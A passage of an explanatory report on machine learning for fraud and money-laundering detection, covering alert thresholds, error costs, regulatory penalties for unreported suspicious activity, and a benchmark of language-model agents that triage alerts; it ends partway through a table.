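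Several payment companies have built such models since 2025. In May 2025, Stripe announced one trained on tens of billions of transactions and reported that its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses rose by 64%. In card testing, criminals try out stolen card numbers to find the ones that still work. The detection rate rose from 59% to 97%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, a podcast interview with Stripe's Emily Sands. This rate measures recall, which means little without the false positive rate.

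Visa's researchers report in *TransactionGPT* (2025) that their model outperformed the one in use by 22% on an important measure of anomaly detection. *TREASURE* (2025), another Visa model, also learns from signals within the payment network, such as the codes card issuers send when they decline a payment. *CADENCE* (2026) mentions similar models from the digital bank Nubank and the fraud-detection company Featurespace.

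*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the bank Revolut pre-trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users, including payments, app use and messages from the bank. After fine-tuning, the model had 17% higher precision and 65% higher recall on fraud than Revolut's specialised model. These figures are relative because Revolut keeps the actual rates secret. The researchers also trained a medium-sized version from scratch to isolate the effect of pre-training. The pre-trained version had 8% higher precision and 17% higher recall, so pre-training helped, but other differences from the specialised model probably mattered too.

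On money laundering, PRAGMA scored 47% lower than Revolut's existing model on a variant of the F1 score that gives more weight to precision. Ostroukhov and colleagues attribute this mainly to PRAGMA processing each customer's history in isolation, while the existing model uses information about the network around the customer. PRAGMA was also at a disadvantage because the researchers only trained a simple weighted sum on its outputs instead of fine-tuning it for laundering. On fraud, fine-tuning the same model raised precision by 24% and recall by 13% compared with that simpler approach.

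### Evidence from live systems

Few-shot meta-learning does not appear to have beaten plain retraining on payments in any published live trial. Chan and colleagues tested stacking on past records, and the tests of Meta-GDN, MetaGAD and Meta-ADD involved no payments. The closest evidence concerns pre-training. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-month trial at Ant International, a payment company, that randomly assigned card payments to one of three models: boosted trees that the company refits periodically, a neural network already in use, and a new pre-trained model that combines payment histories, ordinary features and a graph of users.

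For the first eight weeks, the models only scored payments, and the researchers later checked how much of the fraud was in the 0.5% that each model scored highest. For the next ten weeks, each model intervened in 0.5% of its payments, and the researchers compared chargebacks, the money returned to cardholders who dispute a payment.

| Model | Fraud found in the top 0.5% (first stage) | Chargeback rate compared with boosted trees (second stage) |
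|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, refitted periodically | 7.4% | – |
| Existing neural network | 16.5% | 12.5% lower |
| Pre-trained model | 29.8% | 26.1% lower |

The paper's headline figure is larger, at a 37.9% reduction in losses, but it appears to cover all four months, including the first stage, when none of the models could have prevented losses. The 26% from the second stage is therefore a safer estimate. That figure may still change, because the researchers stopped counting chargebacks eleven days after the trial ended, and many disputes take longer to arrive.

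The trial shows that a bank can do much better than periodically refitted trees, but not how much of the improvement came from pre-training, because the new model is also far larger, with about 7 billion parameters, and uses histories and graph information in ways that the trees cannot. It still returned a score in 47 milliseconds on average, fast enough for card payments.

Han and colleagues tested the effect of pre-training alone on past data by training the same network with and without it. The clearest result came from AlipayHK, a Hong Kong business with only 732 fraudulent payments in its training data. With a tenth of the labels, the pre-trained network found 27.8% of the fraud among the 0.5% of payments it scored highest. The network without pre-training found 10.4%, even with all the labels. At two other groups of merchants, the pre-trained network needed only a quarter of the labels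 to beat the one without pre-training, though by smaller margins. It found 8.3% of the fraud compared with 7.8% in one group, and 10.2% compared with 8.1% in the other.

Pre-training can help even when the histories come from a different business. One of these groups had short customer histories, averaging about 8 events. With a tenth of that group's labels, the network found 8.7% of the fraud after pre-training on the other group's longer histories, and 6.1% after pre-training on the group's own. With a quarter of the labels, pre-training on its own histories worked better.

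## How is the balance between missed cases and wrongful flags set?

When a bank lowers a model's threshold, it catches more criminals but also flags more innocent customers. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, and nobody has agreed on that for money laundering.

### One model at two thresholds

Suppose criminals use 1,000 of a bank's 1,000,000 accounts to launder money. The bank's model scores every account, and the bank is choosing between two thresholds.

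| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Laundering accounts caught | 800 | 600 | 0 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 19,980 | 4,995 | 0 |
| Precision | 3.8% | 10.7% | – |
| Accuracy | 97.98% | 99.46% | 99.9% |

Accuracy is again highest when the bank flags nobody. Precision is more useful, but it can mislead a bank deciding whether to loosen its threshold. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 200 more laundering accounts and flags 14,985 more innocent ones, or about 75 for each extra launderer. Precision among the additional flags is 1.3%, compared with 3.8% overall.

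### Measures for rare crimes

The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. Joining the two points in the table to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.89, which sounds excellent even though most of the model's flags are wrong.

One reason is that the curve does not depend on the base rate, so it stays the same when criminals become rarer and precision falls. Most of the curve's width also covers thresholds that no bank would use. Both thresholds in the table lie in the leftmost 2% of the plot. At a false positive rate of 20%, the bank would flag almost 200,000 innocent customers.

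A precision-recall curve changes with the base rate. *Resolving power* (2023) explains how it is related to the ROC curve. If one model's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, the area under either type of curve ranks the models in the same order. If the ROC curves cross, the rankings can differ, and the precision-recall area favours the model that does better at low false positive rates. Banks usually want that model because they work at low false positive rates. However, the precision-recall curve is hard to estimate accurately from a small number of criminal cases.

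*robROSE* (2020), a paper on fraud detection, recommends the precision-recall area because the AUC can look too optimistic when fraud is rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that rarity alone does not make the precision-recall area the better measure, and warns that this measure can favour improvements for groups in which positive labels are more common.

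A bank can avoid much of this dispute by measuring recall at the number of alerts its staff can handle. In the Indian study of money mules, for example, XGBoost did slightly better than the graph network at 100 alerts but much worse at 500, a difference that a single area under a curve cannot show.

### Putting a price on each error

If a bank can put a price on both errors, it can calculate the threshold. Let p be the probability that a case is criminal, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Then:

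expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of not flagging = p × C_FN

Flagging is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

flag when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a wrongful flag costs $20 and a missed case costs $500, the threshold is 20 ÷ 520, or 3.8%. The bank should therefore flag even an account that is 96% likely to be innocent.

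The rule applies to each account separately, not to the average of all flagged accounts. In the example, the accounts that only the loose threshold flags have an average probability of 1.3%, below the required 3.8%. Most of them should not be flagged, and flagging them raises the total cost. The loose threshold's overall precision is still 3.8% because the other accounts it flags have higher probabilities.

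| Cost of a missed case | Loose threshold | Strict threshold | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $499,600 | $299,900 | $500,000 |
| $5,000 | $1,399,600 | $2,099,900 | $5,000,000 |

If each missed case costs $500, the strict threshold is much cheaper than the loose one, which saves only $400 compared with flagging nobody. The two thresholds cost the same when a missed case costs about $1,500, and at $5,000 the loose one is cheaper.

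Card fraud suits this approach because the bank knows how much money is at stake. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, calculate a separate threshold for every payment. They count costs much as Chan and colleagues did in the 1990s: the amount of the payment for a missed fraud, and a fixed sum for any review. The threshold is then:

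cost of a review ÷ amount of the payment

If a review costs €10, the bank should flag a €1,000 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 1%. For a €50 payment, the threshold is 20%. Höppner and colleagues also build these costs into training, so that missing a large fraud counts for more than missing a small one. Their fixed review cost leaves out the annoyance to an honest cardholder, but a bank can add an estimate of it.

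In money laundering, the size of a payment is a poor guide to the harm. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, mentions $7 billion in Russian funds that passed through the Bank of New York and the $0.5 million that terrorists transferred for the attacks of 11 September 2001. A formula that measured harm by amount would rate the Russian funds as 14,000 times worse than the terrorists' transfers.

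The choice of threshold also depends on whose costs the bank counts, since a missed case may cost the bank much less than it costs the victims of the underlying crime. In the example, a bank that puts the cost of a missed case at $500 would choose the strict threshold, while a government that puts it at $5,000 would want the loose one, and improving the model would not settle their disagreement.

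### Calibration

The cost rule works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match actual probabilities. For example, about 4% of the cases it scores at 4% should turn out to be criminal. A model can rank cases very well and still be badly calibrated.

Training on balanced data is a common cause. Suppose half of the training cases were criminal, but only one account in 1,000 is criminal in practice. After the base-rate correction described earlier, a score of about 97.6% corresponds to a true probability of 3.8%. A bank that flagged every score above 3.8% would flag far too many accounts.

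How a model combines payments can also matter. Lim and colleagues tested versions of their laundering model that averaged an account's payments, and found that scores could shift substantially when a fuller history replaced a short one. The same score could therefore mean different things for a new customer and a long-standing one.

*ERP-RiskBench* (2026) describes a standard remedy, Platt scaling, which converts raw scores into probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve to the outcomes of past cases. The bank can check the result with a reliability diagram, which groups cases by predicted probability and plots the share of each group that was actually criminal. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that a bank with calibrated probabilities can respond to a new base rate or new costs by adjusting its decision rule.

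Alternatively, the bank can try many thresholds on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This works even if the scores are not probabilities, but the bank still needs to know the costs and the correct labels.

In money laundering detection, calibrated scores give the probability that an investigator would report an account, not the probability that the account is used to launder money. The scores will also be too low for kinds of laundering the old rules missed, because of selective labels.

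### Limits on investigators' time

Many banks start from the number of alerts their staff can examine. If the team has time for 2,000 alerts a month, the bank can examine the 2,000 with the highest scores. This method needs only a good ranking, not calibrated probabilities.

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that combined both approaches in a trial. Between 70 and 100 rules raised alerts, and a random forest scored the alerts from selected rules on a scale of 1 to 100. Staff who planned the team's workload used the scores to put high-risk alerts first, and the software closed the lowest-scoring ones.

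A limit on staff time also implies a cost for each missed case, even if nobody chose that figure. Suppose an investigation costs $20, and the last account the team has time for has a 2% probability of laundering. By the cost rule, stopping there makes sense if a missed case costs about $980. If the bank halves the team, it stops at a higher probability, as though a missed case cost less.

Banks often judge their settings by the share of alerts that lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). Protiviti (2023), a consultancy, warns against relying on that ratio alone. A bank could improve it by raising the threshold and missing more laundering. Protiviti would also consider how many warning signs the system covers and whether auditors and regulators have criticised it. Such criticism may push a bank towards more alerts, since a regulator can object to a missed case more easily than to a wasted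 investigation.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Many sources say that 90% to 95% of laundering alerts are false, but most take the figure from other sources. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a paper on Columbia University's website, gives this range as an average. Furst (2017), in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, attributes it to the accounting firm PwC without explaining how PwC arrived at it. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) cites another work for the claim that over 98% of alarms "can be" false, which is weaker than saying that they usually are.

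As early as 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, considered using artificial intelligence to screen wire transfers. OTA's *Information Technologies for Control of Money Laundering* estimated that about 0.05% of transfers were laundering and predicted "a high proportion of false positives". With about 700,000 transfers a day, a system with the recall and false positive rate of the loose threshold above would catch 280 laundering transfers each day and flag almost 14,000 innocent ones, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong.

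*The Effectiveness of Transaction Monitoring* (2010) is an early survey by ACAMS, an association of anti-money laundering specialists, and the accounting firm EY. They asked compliance officers at just over 50 large financial institutions to estimate what percentage of their alerts were "productive". More than half said 10% or less, and a fifth said less than 3%. But the average was 24%, because several institutions reported more than 50%.

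These figures were estimates, and "productive" meant only that an alert was worth investigating, even if the investigation found nothing suspicious. Later research often uses a stricter test. In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021), an alert is a true positive only if investigators judge it suspicious and must therefore file a SAR.

The share of alerts counted as false depends heavily on the definition used. In research data from the Norwegian bank DNB, about 12% of the transactions that raised alerts became part of a case, but only 4.4% ended in a report. About 88% were therefore false if a true alert is one that becomes part of a case, and about 96% if it must end in a report. These figures cover transactions in a research dataset, not all of the bank's alerts, but they are among the best published because they come from the bank's records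 of what investigators decided.

The 95% figure is therefore plausible as the share of alerts that do not lead to a report, but it does not measure how many flagged customers are innocent.

### How many reports the authorities use

Nobody seems to know what share of SARs is useful to the US authorities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies usually do not keep track. Congress had told the Justice Department to supply figures such as arrest and conviction rates linked to the reports, but the department had not yet done so, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*.

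According to a much-repeated estimate from the consultancy McKinsey, authorities do not act on 80% to 90% of the SARs that follow from alerts. FF News quotes the estimate by way of a software company, NetGuardians, without a definition of acting on a report. An investigator who finds a SAR in a database search and uses it to identify a second bank account may never record that it helped.

US law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of currency transaction reports between 2014 and 2023, according to GAO figures cited in regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Banks must file these reports for large cash transactions, whether or not they look suspicious. If the $10,000 threshold, set in 1972, had risen with inflation, it would have been $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014.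 Banks file SARs when they suspect wrongdoing, so the 5.4% is a poor guide to how often investigators use SARs.

Italy has better information on the quality of reports because its financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives them, rates each one. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, studied reports from 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. The agency rated half of the reports as high-risk, while the banks had rated about 65% that way. A high rating does not mean that a report led to a conviction.

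### The "crying wolf" argument

Takáts argues that heavy penalties for missed laundering can make banks report so much that the reports lose their value. His model has a bank and a government, and a payment that may or may not be laundering:

1. The bank can pay to monitor the payment. If it does, it gets an imperfect signal that the payment is either suspicious or ordinary.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The report cannot express how suspicious the bank is.
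3. The government decides how hard to investigate, depending only on whether it has received a report.
4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent payment.

Larger fines for unreported laundering give banks a reason to report payments that are less likely to be laundering. Suppose, as an invented example, that a report costs $100 to prepare and the government would uncover 10% of unreported laundering. A suspicious payment has a 30% chance of being laundering, and an ordinary one has a 1% chance. If the bank doesn't report the suspicious payment, its expected loss is 3% of the fine (30% × 10%), so it files a report if the fine is above about $3,300. For the ordinary payment, the expected loss is 0.1% of the fine, so the bank files a report only if the fine is above $100,000.

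A fine between these amounts makes the bank report only suspicious payments, if it is also high enough to make monitoring worthwhile. If the fine is above $100,000, the bank reports every payment. The government then learns nothing from a report, and prosecutes no more laundering than it would if banks reported nothing. This is worse than having no fines, because the bank still pays for the monitoring and the reports.

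Takáts concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government will then investigate more, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught. If the government uncovered 50% of unreported laundering instead of 10%, the bank in the example would start reporting everything once the fine passed $20,000.

Software that makes reports cheaper encourages a bank to report everything, but better detection has the opposite effect. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the bank would report everything at a fine of only $10,000. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each report, especially as reports become cheaper to prepare. A more accurate model lowers the chance that an ordinary-looking payment is laundering. If that chance fell from 1% to 0.1% and reports still cost $100, the fine could rise to $1 million before the bank reported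 everything, assuming the government investigated as before.

Some of the assumptions are better supported than others. Fines do fall mainly on banks that report too little. But a real SAR describes what the bank found, so investigators can tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. Regulators also usually penalise a bank for failures in its system, not for one missed payment. Takáts accepts this, but argues that regulators judge the system by whether it catches payments that later prove suspicious.

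Most contact with regulators does not lead to a large fine. US agencies cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations of the Bank Secrecy Act each year from 2015 to 2018, according to regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). Only a small percentage of the violations involved weaknesses that could require formal enforcement. Frequent minor criticism might still encourage cautious reporting, but the model does not include this effect.

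### Do penalties make reports worse?

Takáts supports the argument with American figures. FinCEN's fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not they suspected anything.

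The timing fits, but it is weak evidence that the reports caused the decline. The amount of laundering is uncertain, and prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the attacks of 2001. Takáts describes the evidence as scattered and offers the policies as suggestions for debate.

Gara and colleagues tested the idea more directly by comparing Italian banks before and after inspections with similar banks that were not inspected. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports. Reports that the agency rated low-risk and high-risk increased by similar amounts, and the high-risk share did not change significantly. The increase came mainly from banks where the inspectors took action afterwards, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine.

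This is good evidence that moderate pressure can produce more useful reports, but it doesn't refute Takáts. In his model, raising pressure from a low level also improves reporting, and only excessive pressure does harm. Gara and colleagues could not test each type of penalty separately, so their results do not show what very large fines would do. They also found signs that banks were trying to look diligent. After an inspection, banks rated a larger share of their reports as high-risk, but the share that the agency rated as high-risk did not rise.

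The same paper summarises research by Unger and van Waarden that fits Takáts's argument better. When the Netherlands and the United States gave banks more discretion over what to report, the reports became more informative only in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on education. In the United States, which relied on harsh sanctions, banks filed more reports.

### The case for more reports

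dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reach a less favourable view of Italian reporting but see a benefit in it. They studied the years 2009 to 2012, after Italy had asked banks to use more of their own judgement. They conclude that banks probably reported more innocent customers but missed less laundering. Nobody can observe missed laundering, so they inferred that part from their theoretical model.

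In that model, someone decides whether to launder money by comparing the gain with the added risk of punishment:

deterrence = expected sanction × (chance of a report if guilty − chance of a report if innocent)

If the bank in the first example reported every account it flagged, the difference between a launderer's chance of being reported and an innocent customer's would be 78 percentage points at the loose threshold (80% − 2%) and 59.5 at the strict one (60% − 0.5%). By this measure the loose threshold deters more laundering, although it flags four times as many innocent accounts. The 15,000 additional flags hardly affect the result because they raise each innocent customer's chance of a report by only 1.5 percentage points.

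In the formula, however, a report carries the same expected sanction no matter how many reports there are. Takáts instead assumes that each new report makes the others less useful. That is closer to the truth if investigators read reports one by one, because many weak reports make the strong ones harder to find. But US investigators mostly search a database for a name, so irrelevant reports about other people hardly get in their way. This weakens the crying wolf argument but does not remove it, since somebody still has to look for cases that no investigator knows about yet.

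Some in the American banking industry argue that the reports banks file under the Bank Secrecy Act do little to catch launderers, while law enforcement agencies oppose any cut, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. Their incentives differ because only the banks pay for the reports. Across 11 institutions that the Government Accountability Office examined, reporting requirements made up an average of 28% of the cost of complying with the Act.

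A bank can also raise more alerts without filing more reports. Investigating some accounts just below the threshold would show which launderers the threshold misses and provide labels for training. In the first example, 1,000 accounts drawn at random from those between the two thresholds would include about 13 launderers, compared with about one if they were drawn from all the bank's accounts. The other 987 or so customers would be innocent, and the bank would have examined their accounts partly to test its system.

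## Can software be trusted to dismiss alerts without a person?

Software can safely dismiss some alerts if the bank keeps investigating a sample of the dismissed alerts and corrects the system when the sample contains suspicious activity. In June 2026 a US regulator penalised Merrill Lynch, a stockbroker owned by Bank of America, after the two companies had taken such samples for years without acting on the results.

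Companies now also sell agents built on language models that investigate alerts and write up their decisions. In a test published in December 2026, the best model handled only 43% of cases properly, so it would be risky to let such models close alerts without human review.

### How automated triage works

Automated triage is a second round of screening. The bank's rules and models have already raised the alerts, and another program decides which of them an investigator will read:

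1. It groups alerts that seem to belong together, such as those about one customer.
2. It gives each group a score.
3. It passes groups that reach a threshold to investigators, and closes the rest or leaves them until they expire.

Grouping helps because a large cash deposit or a transfer abroad may be innocent on its own, but a customer who makes one straight after the other deserves a closer look.

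A good triage system would close most alerts, and a perfect one could have closed more than 95% of those in the research data from DNB. But a bank gets little warning if its system closes the wrong ones, because a wrongly closed alert looks the same in its records as a correctly closed one.

### Testing below the line

A bank can find out what the system misses by investigating a random sample of the groups that scored below the threshold. Practitioners call this below-the-line testing. The main result is the SAR yield, the share of investigated groups that lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR).

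The table shows invented results for a bank with a threshold of 20.

| Score | Groups | Investigated | Reportable | SAR yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 15 to 19 | 10,000 | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| 10 to 14 | 20,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Below 10 | 60,000 | 200 | 0 | 0% |

If the samples are representative, the bank finds 1,000 of roughly 2,600 reportable groups, missing about 1,200 with scores of 15 to 19 and about 400 with scores of 10 to 14.

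The groups below 10 are harder to judge. Investigators found nothing reportable in their sample of 200, but there would be a 5% chance of that even if 1.5% of these groups, or 900, were reportable. To rule out more than 60 reportable groups with the same confidence, they would have to examine about 3,000 and find none.

The results also suggest that the scoring is flawed, because groups with 15 to 19 points are more likely to be reportable than those above the threshold. The bank could lower its threshold to 15, but that would double the number of investigations. A better score might find many of the same cases with less work.

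Below-the-line testing cannot find laundering that never raised an alert. It also relies on the investigators' judgement being correct, so it will miss any laundering they fail to recognise.

### Merrill Lynch and the 20-point threshold

Merrill relied on Bank of America's monitoring system to find suspicious activity, although it remained legally responsible for its own reports. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) explains how that system worked. (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stockbrokers.)

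A program called Event Processor collected alerts from automated monitoring and from employees who had noticed something odd. It grouped the alerts and gave each group a risk score. Groups with 20 points or more became cases for investigators. Nobody investigated the others unless new alerts raised their scores.

Event Processor also "retired" an alert if it was 13 months old and its group had not become a case, and put the newer alerts into a new group. This could hide a slow scheme. The SEC does not explain how the program calculated its scores, but suppose that each alert added 6 points and that a customer triggered one every five months. The score would reach 18 with the third alert. The first alert would expire before the fourth arrived, so the fourth would only bring the score back to 18, and the customer could continue for years without an investigation.

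Bank of America and Merrill regularly tested groups below the threshold. By April 2020 at the latest, the tests showed that some of these groups would lead to SARs if investigated. The estimated yield was sometimes higher than for groups at or above the threshold, which suggests that the scoring was faulty as well as the threshold. The companies left the threshold unchanged until December 2023.

According to the SEC, the unreported activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars. It included transfers with no apparent purpose, cash transactions that looked like structuring, and activity by people who had already been the subject of suspicious activity reports. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) puts the number of missing reports in the hundreds, while the order refers only to "numerous" reports.

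After lowering the threshold, the companies reviewed old groups and Merrill filed many of the missing reports. It agreed to pay $7.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. This was its third SEC penalty for unfiled SARs since 2017. In a statement to Private Banker International, the bank said it continually reviews and improves its systems.

The order does not explain why the threshold stayed in place for so long. FinTech Global's *Why Merrill Lynch’s $7.5m penalty should worry AML teams* points to a general reason: a lower threshold creates more work, so a bank has to pay for more investigators.

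Testing a sample of accounts identifies a few suspicious ones and shows that there are probably more among those nobody examined, but not which ones. The SEC still concluded that the test results gave Merrill reason to suspect that certain groups would lead to SARs, and held the firm responsible for not investigating them. This reasoning could tempt firms to test less, to avoid results they would have to act on. But regulators also criticise banks for weak testing, as they did in a May 2026 case described below.

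### How much of the Bank of America penalty concerns triage?

The $1.2 billion penalty that FinCEN imposed on Bank of America in October 2026 probably relates partly to the same system. MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* explains that this figure includes a $750 million penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, because FinCEN credited that penalty towards its own.

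The best evidence for the connection is the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024), issued against the bank that December. The OCC found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for deciding when to investigate an alert. Event Processor made this decision, and according to the SEC it was part of a company-wide programme. The OCC also found that the bank had not devoted enough resources to investigations.

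Part of this criticism appears again in the 2026 penalty. According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), the OCC found that the bank had known for years that it was failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to investigators.

But the old threshold cannot explain all of the bank's failures, because the bank lowered it in December 2023 and the OCC found that the bank was still failing to escalate suspicious activity more than a year after the 2024 order. FinCEN covers conduct from January 2018 to July 2025, a longer period than the SEC covers.

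The agencies also found failures that had little to do with triage:

- The bank did not properly check accounts that it held for foreign banks, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026).
- A gap in its monitoring let through transactions that may have disguised criminal money as payment for traded goods.
- Key staff lacked training, and the bank's auditors overlooked problems that examiners later found.
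- It was slow to respond to concerns about customers who received money from unknown third parties, as Akiva, in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, reports.

Bank of America reported more than $5 billion in suspicious activity late or not at all, according to Brown (2026) in *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations*. Brown does not break the penalty down by failure, so it is unclear how much of it concerns alerts that nobody read. Officials said the bank put revenue first, limited its spending on compliance, and sometimes relied on law enforcement and other outsiders to find suspicious activity. The bank responded that it had invested billions of dollars in technology and assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime.

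Bank of America admitted that it had violated the Bank Secrecy Act "willfully". In civil cases under the Act, that word also covers reckless disregard, so the admission does not mean that the bank set out to help launderers.

### A New York bank that closed most of its alerts

In May 2026 the OCC announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. According to the law firm Willkie's summary, *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026), the bank's triage system had "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that it should have passed on for further review.

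Closing a high percentage of alerts can be justified, but the bank needed evidence that those alerts were harmless, and the OCC found that its independent testing was weak. The bank's payment business had grown considerably since 2020, partly through cross-border payments, and its controls had not kept up. A threshold that suited its earlier customers may not have suited the new ones. The OCC also found that the bank did not understand what some customers' businesses did, which would make it hard for software or a person to recognise unusual payments.

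The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The OCC ordered it to hire an outside consultant to assess its programme and to draw up a plan to correct the faults.

### Was machine learning to blame?

These were mainly failures in how the banks supervised their systems. At Merrill, the tests revealed the problem, but the people responsible did not act on it. The SEC's order does not mention machine learning, and Willkie does not say whether the New York bank used any. A bank can do below-the-line testing on scores from either hand-written rules or a trained model.

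A trained model like DNB's might have ranked Merrill's alerts better, because it could have learned how much weight to give a customer's earlier alerts and reports. But Merrill would still have needed a sensible threshold and somebody willing to change it.

Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* reports that the Bank of America case has made compliance officers wary about how monitoring technology is overseen. They also see a risk in giving in-house investigators too little authority.

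### Agents that investigate alerts

Besides scoring an alert, an agent built on a language model can look up the customer's know-your-customer data, go through the payments, check the other parties and compare its findings with the bank's policy. It then recommends closing or escalating the alert and writes down its reasons. A written record is useful because a bank may have to justify its decision later. The OCC's 2024 order, for instance, required Bank of America to document what it did with alerts from every source.

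Bretton AI (2026), which sells such agents, said in February that AI excels at "high-volume, repetitive" first-line reviews, the quick checks that decide whether an alert becomes a case. It said the more complex investigations that follow need experienced people.

In December, Bretton published L1 AML Bench, a test of 14 general-purpose models on 79 of these first-line investigations. A model passed a case only if it made the right decision about escalation and also produced an accurate record that a bank could defend. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, gives the results for the top five:

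| Model | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% |

With only 79 cases, the margin of error on the top score is about 11 percentage points, so the ranking of these five models may be due to chance.

Across all the models, 65% of decisions matched those of human analysts, but only 28% also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. More than half of the matching decisions therefore had inadequate reasoning or documentation. The average pass rate fell to 13% on complex cases, where the customer had dealt with at least ten other parties. On 24 of the 79 cases, no model passed.

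A model could correctly escalate a suspicious customer and still fail because its record of the case was poor. The 43% therefore doesn't measure recall, and it doesn't support Randall's conclusion that AI "catches less than half".

The 65% agreement is the more relevant figure for a bank that wants software to close alerts, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the cases called for escalation. If half did, a coin toss would have agreed with the analysts 50% of the time. Randall also doesn't report how often two analysts would agree, and even skilled analysts would probably differ on some cases.

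To illustrate this level of agreement, suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, 500 of which deserve escalation, and an agent judges alerts correctly 65% of the time, whether or not they deserve escalation.

| | Agent escalates | Agent closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves escalation | 325 | 175 | 500 |
| Innocent | 3,325 | 6,175 | 9,500 |
| Total | 3,650 | 6,350 | 10,000 |

The agent would cut the investigators' work by nearly two-thirds, but it would also close 35% of the alerts that needed escalation. Other models may be more or less cautious. Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they wrongly escalated innocent activity.

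For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions came from poor judgement rather than errors in the data. The models often identified the warning signs and still drew the wrong conclusion. A person reading the agent's record might notice this without repeating the whole investigation, which is an argument for using agents to prepare cases for investigators. The error would probably go unnoticed if the agent closed the alert and nobody read the record.

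Bretton has a commercial interest in these results because low scores for general-purpose models could persuade banks to buy a specialised product. The published scores do not show how well Bretton's own agents perform. The low scores also fit poorly with Bretton's claim that AI excels at first-line reviews.

### What users' results can show

It is easier to show that software saves time than that it closes the right alerts. Bretton AI reports that Meso, a company that helps people convert money to and from digital assets, cut the time it spent handling alerts by 90% and the number of false positives its staff handled by 95% after adopting Bretton's agents. Bretton also claims that investigations became more accurate, but gives no figure for how many suspicious customers the agents missed. That figure matters because a program that closed every alert would spare staff all the false positives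 but miss every suspicious customer.

Below-the-line testing could supply the missing figure. Bretton AI lets customers set a separate quality-check rate for each type of decision an agent can make, so a bank could check a larger share of closed alerts than of escalated ones. The bank would still have to investigate at least some of the sampled alerts from scratch, because a reviewer who sees only the agent's record may not notice what is missing from it.

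Agents are in some ways harder to test than a fixed score. With a score, the bank can concentrate on alerts just below the threshold, where mistakes are most likely, but an agent that only answers "close" or "escalate" doesn't show which alerts to concentrate on. An agent may also give different answers if it reviews the same alert twice. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model, the bank has to test again, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

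## What happens to customers who are wrongly flagged?

When a bank declines an innocent customer's card payment, the customer can usually resolve the problem within minutes. A closed account or a fraud marker in a shared database can take months to undo, and the customer may never find out what caused it. If the bank has also filed a suspicious activity report (SAR), the law generally forbids it to tell the customer about the report.

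### From a declined card to a closed account

The table lists what a bank can do to a customer it has flagged. The time limits are British.

| What the bank does | How long it can last | How the customer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
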